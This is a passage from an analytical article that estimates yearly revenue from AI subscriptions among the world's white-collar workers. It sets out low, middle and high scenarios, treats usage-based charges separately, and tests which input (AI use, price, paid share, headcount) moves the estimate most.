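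The lower revenue figure is barely above October's run rate, so at that level Anthropic would have almost stopped growing. Tunguz's firm, Theory Ventures, told Fried that the valuation would require 50% growth. These analysts disagree about how much Anthropic must earn, but their answers all depend on the price investors pay. If the valuation doubled, the required revenue would rise sharply even if the number of customers stayed the same.

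### Three cases for white-collar subscriptions

The evidence on headcount, use, payment and price allows a calculation specific to white-collar subscriptions. Each of the three undated cases below gives the yearly revenue if all its inputs were true at the same time.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar workers | 615 million | 615 million | 615 million |
| Share who use AI at work | 35% | 60% | 75% |
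| Share of those users with a paid plan | 37% | 46% | 56% |
| People with a paid plan | 80 million | 170 million | 258 million |
| Plans per paying person | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| Revenue per plan per month | $17 | $24 | $30 |
| **Yearly subscription revenue** | **$18 billion** | **$55 billion** | **$105 billion** |
| Yearly usage-based charges, not included above | $4 billion | $8 billion | $124 billion |

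Nobody has measured AI use among white-collar workers worldwide, so the first percentage is based on narrower surveys. The low case uses 35%, about halfway between the share of all workers who used AI in the European Union in 2025 (23%) and in the United States in May 2026 (45%). The middle case assumes that white-collar workers everywhere use AI as much as American business and finance staff do now. The high case uses 75%, the highest share of American white-collar workers consistent with the July poll under the broad definition.

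The paid shares come from the American poll in March. The high case assumes the answers are accurate, the low case assumes that half of the reported employer plans were really free, and the middle case is halfway between. All three may be too high for poorer countries, where fewer people can afford a plan.

The factor of 1.125 accounts for workers with a second subscription, and comes from the earlier estimate that about 80 million people hold 90 million plans. The $17 price is the average sellers would receive from those 80 million people if everyone had an ordinary plan at regional prices. The average is $24 if one subscriber in 20 has a $100 plan and the others pay $20. The high case uses the full list price of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

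The low case starts from surveys instead of sales, but it gives the same 80 million paying people as the count based on ChatGPT and Copilot subscriptions. The match is mildly reassuring, though it depends partly on the choice of 35%.

Current sales are probably already above the low case. At American list prices, the white-collar customers of ChatGPT and Copilot would pay $19 billion to $25 billion a year, depending on how many have Go instead of Plus. Discounts and lower local prices reduce that total, but it excludes Claude, whose subscriptions brought in revenue at an annual rate of nearly $15 billion in the third quarter. Sacra reports that about 40 million smaller customers provided 26% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September. They paid an average of about $230 each, close to the price of a year of Claude Pro. Many of them must be white-collar workers, particularly programmers.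 The market would end up in the low case only if sellers lost revenue, perhaps because employers cancelled idle seats and programmers moved from $100 plans to usage-based billing.

The middle case needs about twice as many subscribers as the low one, and fairly high prices in rich countries. If a quarter of subscribers lived elsewhere and paid about $7, the rest would have to pay an average of $30 for the overall average to reach $24. That is possible if many employers pay full price for Copilot or buy premium seats.

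The high case is harder to believe. It requires more subscribers than there are white-collar workers in high-income countries, so many would have to live in poorer ones. If a third did and paid about $7 a month each, subscribers in rich countries would have to pay more than $40 a month on average, but competition has so far kept most ordinary plans at about $20.

### Usage on its own line

The usage line covers extra charges for office work, such as Microsoft's Copilot Credits. In the low and middle cases, one in ten paying users spends $40 a month on these charges, which is the value of Microsoft's default limit. In the high case, every paying user spends that amount.

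The estimate ranges from $4 billion to $124 billion because there is so little evidence on how many office workers will give agents long tasks. Adding it to the subscription estimate would hide that uncertainty. It would also make the high case look like a $229 billion forecast for seats, when more than half of that total would depend on working habits that only a small minority of people had in 2026.

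These amounts leave out most spending on AI agents for programmers and all spending by companies that build AI into their own products. Programmers are white-collar workers, so an estimate of all employer spending on AI for white-collar staff should include their usage, but sellers don't publish it separately from other usage revenue.

The high case, including usage charges, would cover only about a third of JPMorgan's $650 billion, and the middle case a tenth.

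### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Lower value | Higher value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who use AI (35% or 75%) | $32 billion | $69 billion | $37 billion |
| Revenue per plan (\$17 or \$30) | $39 billion | $69 billion | $30 billion |
| Paid share of users (37% or 56%) | $44 billion | $67 billion | $23 billion |
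| White-collar workers (560 or 670 million) | $50 billion | $60 billion | $10 billion |

The share of workers who use AI affects the revenue estimate most, mainly because its range is so wide. A good survey of office workers in Brazil, India and Indonesia could narrow that range considerably. But new users add this much revenue only if they are as likely to pay as existing ones. If use rose from 60% to 75% and all the extra users stayed on free plans, subscription revenue would remain at $55 billion.

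Headcount affects the estimate least, as long as the definition of white-collar work stays the same. The narrow definition, which covers about 340 million workers worldwide, lowers the middle case to $30 billion, while including teachers and health workers raises it to $72 billion. These totals overstate the effect of the definition, because people in the narrow group use AI more than average and most health workers use it less. Still, two analysts who differ only on whether teachers are white-collar workers could publish quite different totals.

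The paid share may have the most room to rise above the table's range. Its upper value is what American workers reported in 2026, and employers could raise it much further by buying a seat for everyone who uses AI. If all users in the middle case had a paid plan, revenue would be $120 billion, more than in the high case. But employers would need a reason to pay for the many people who now manage with a free version.
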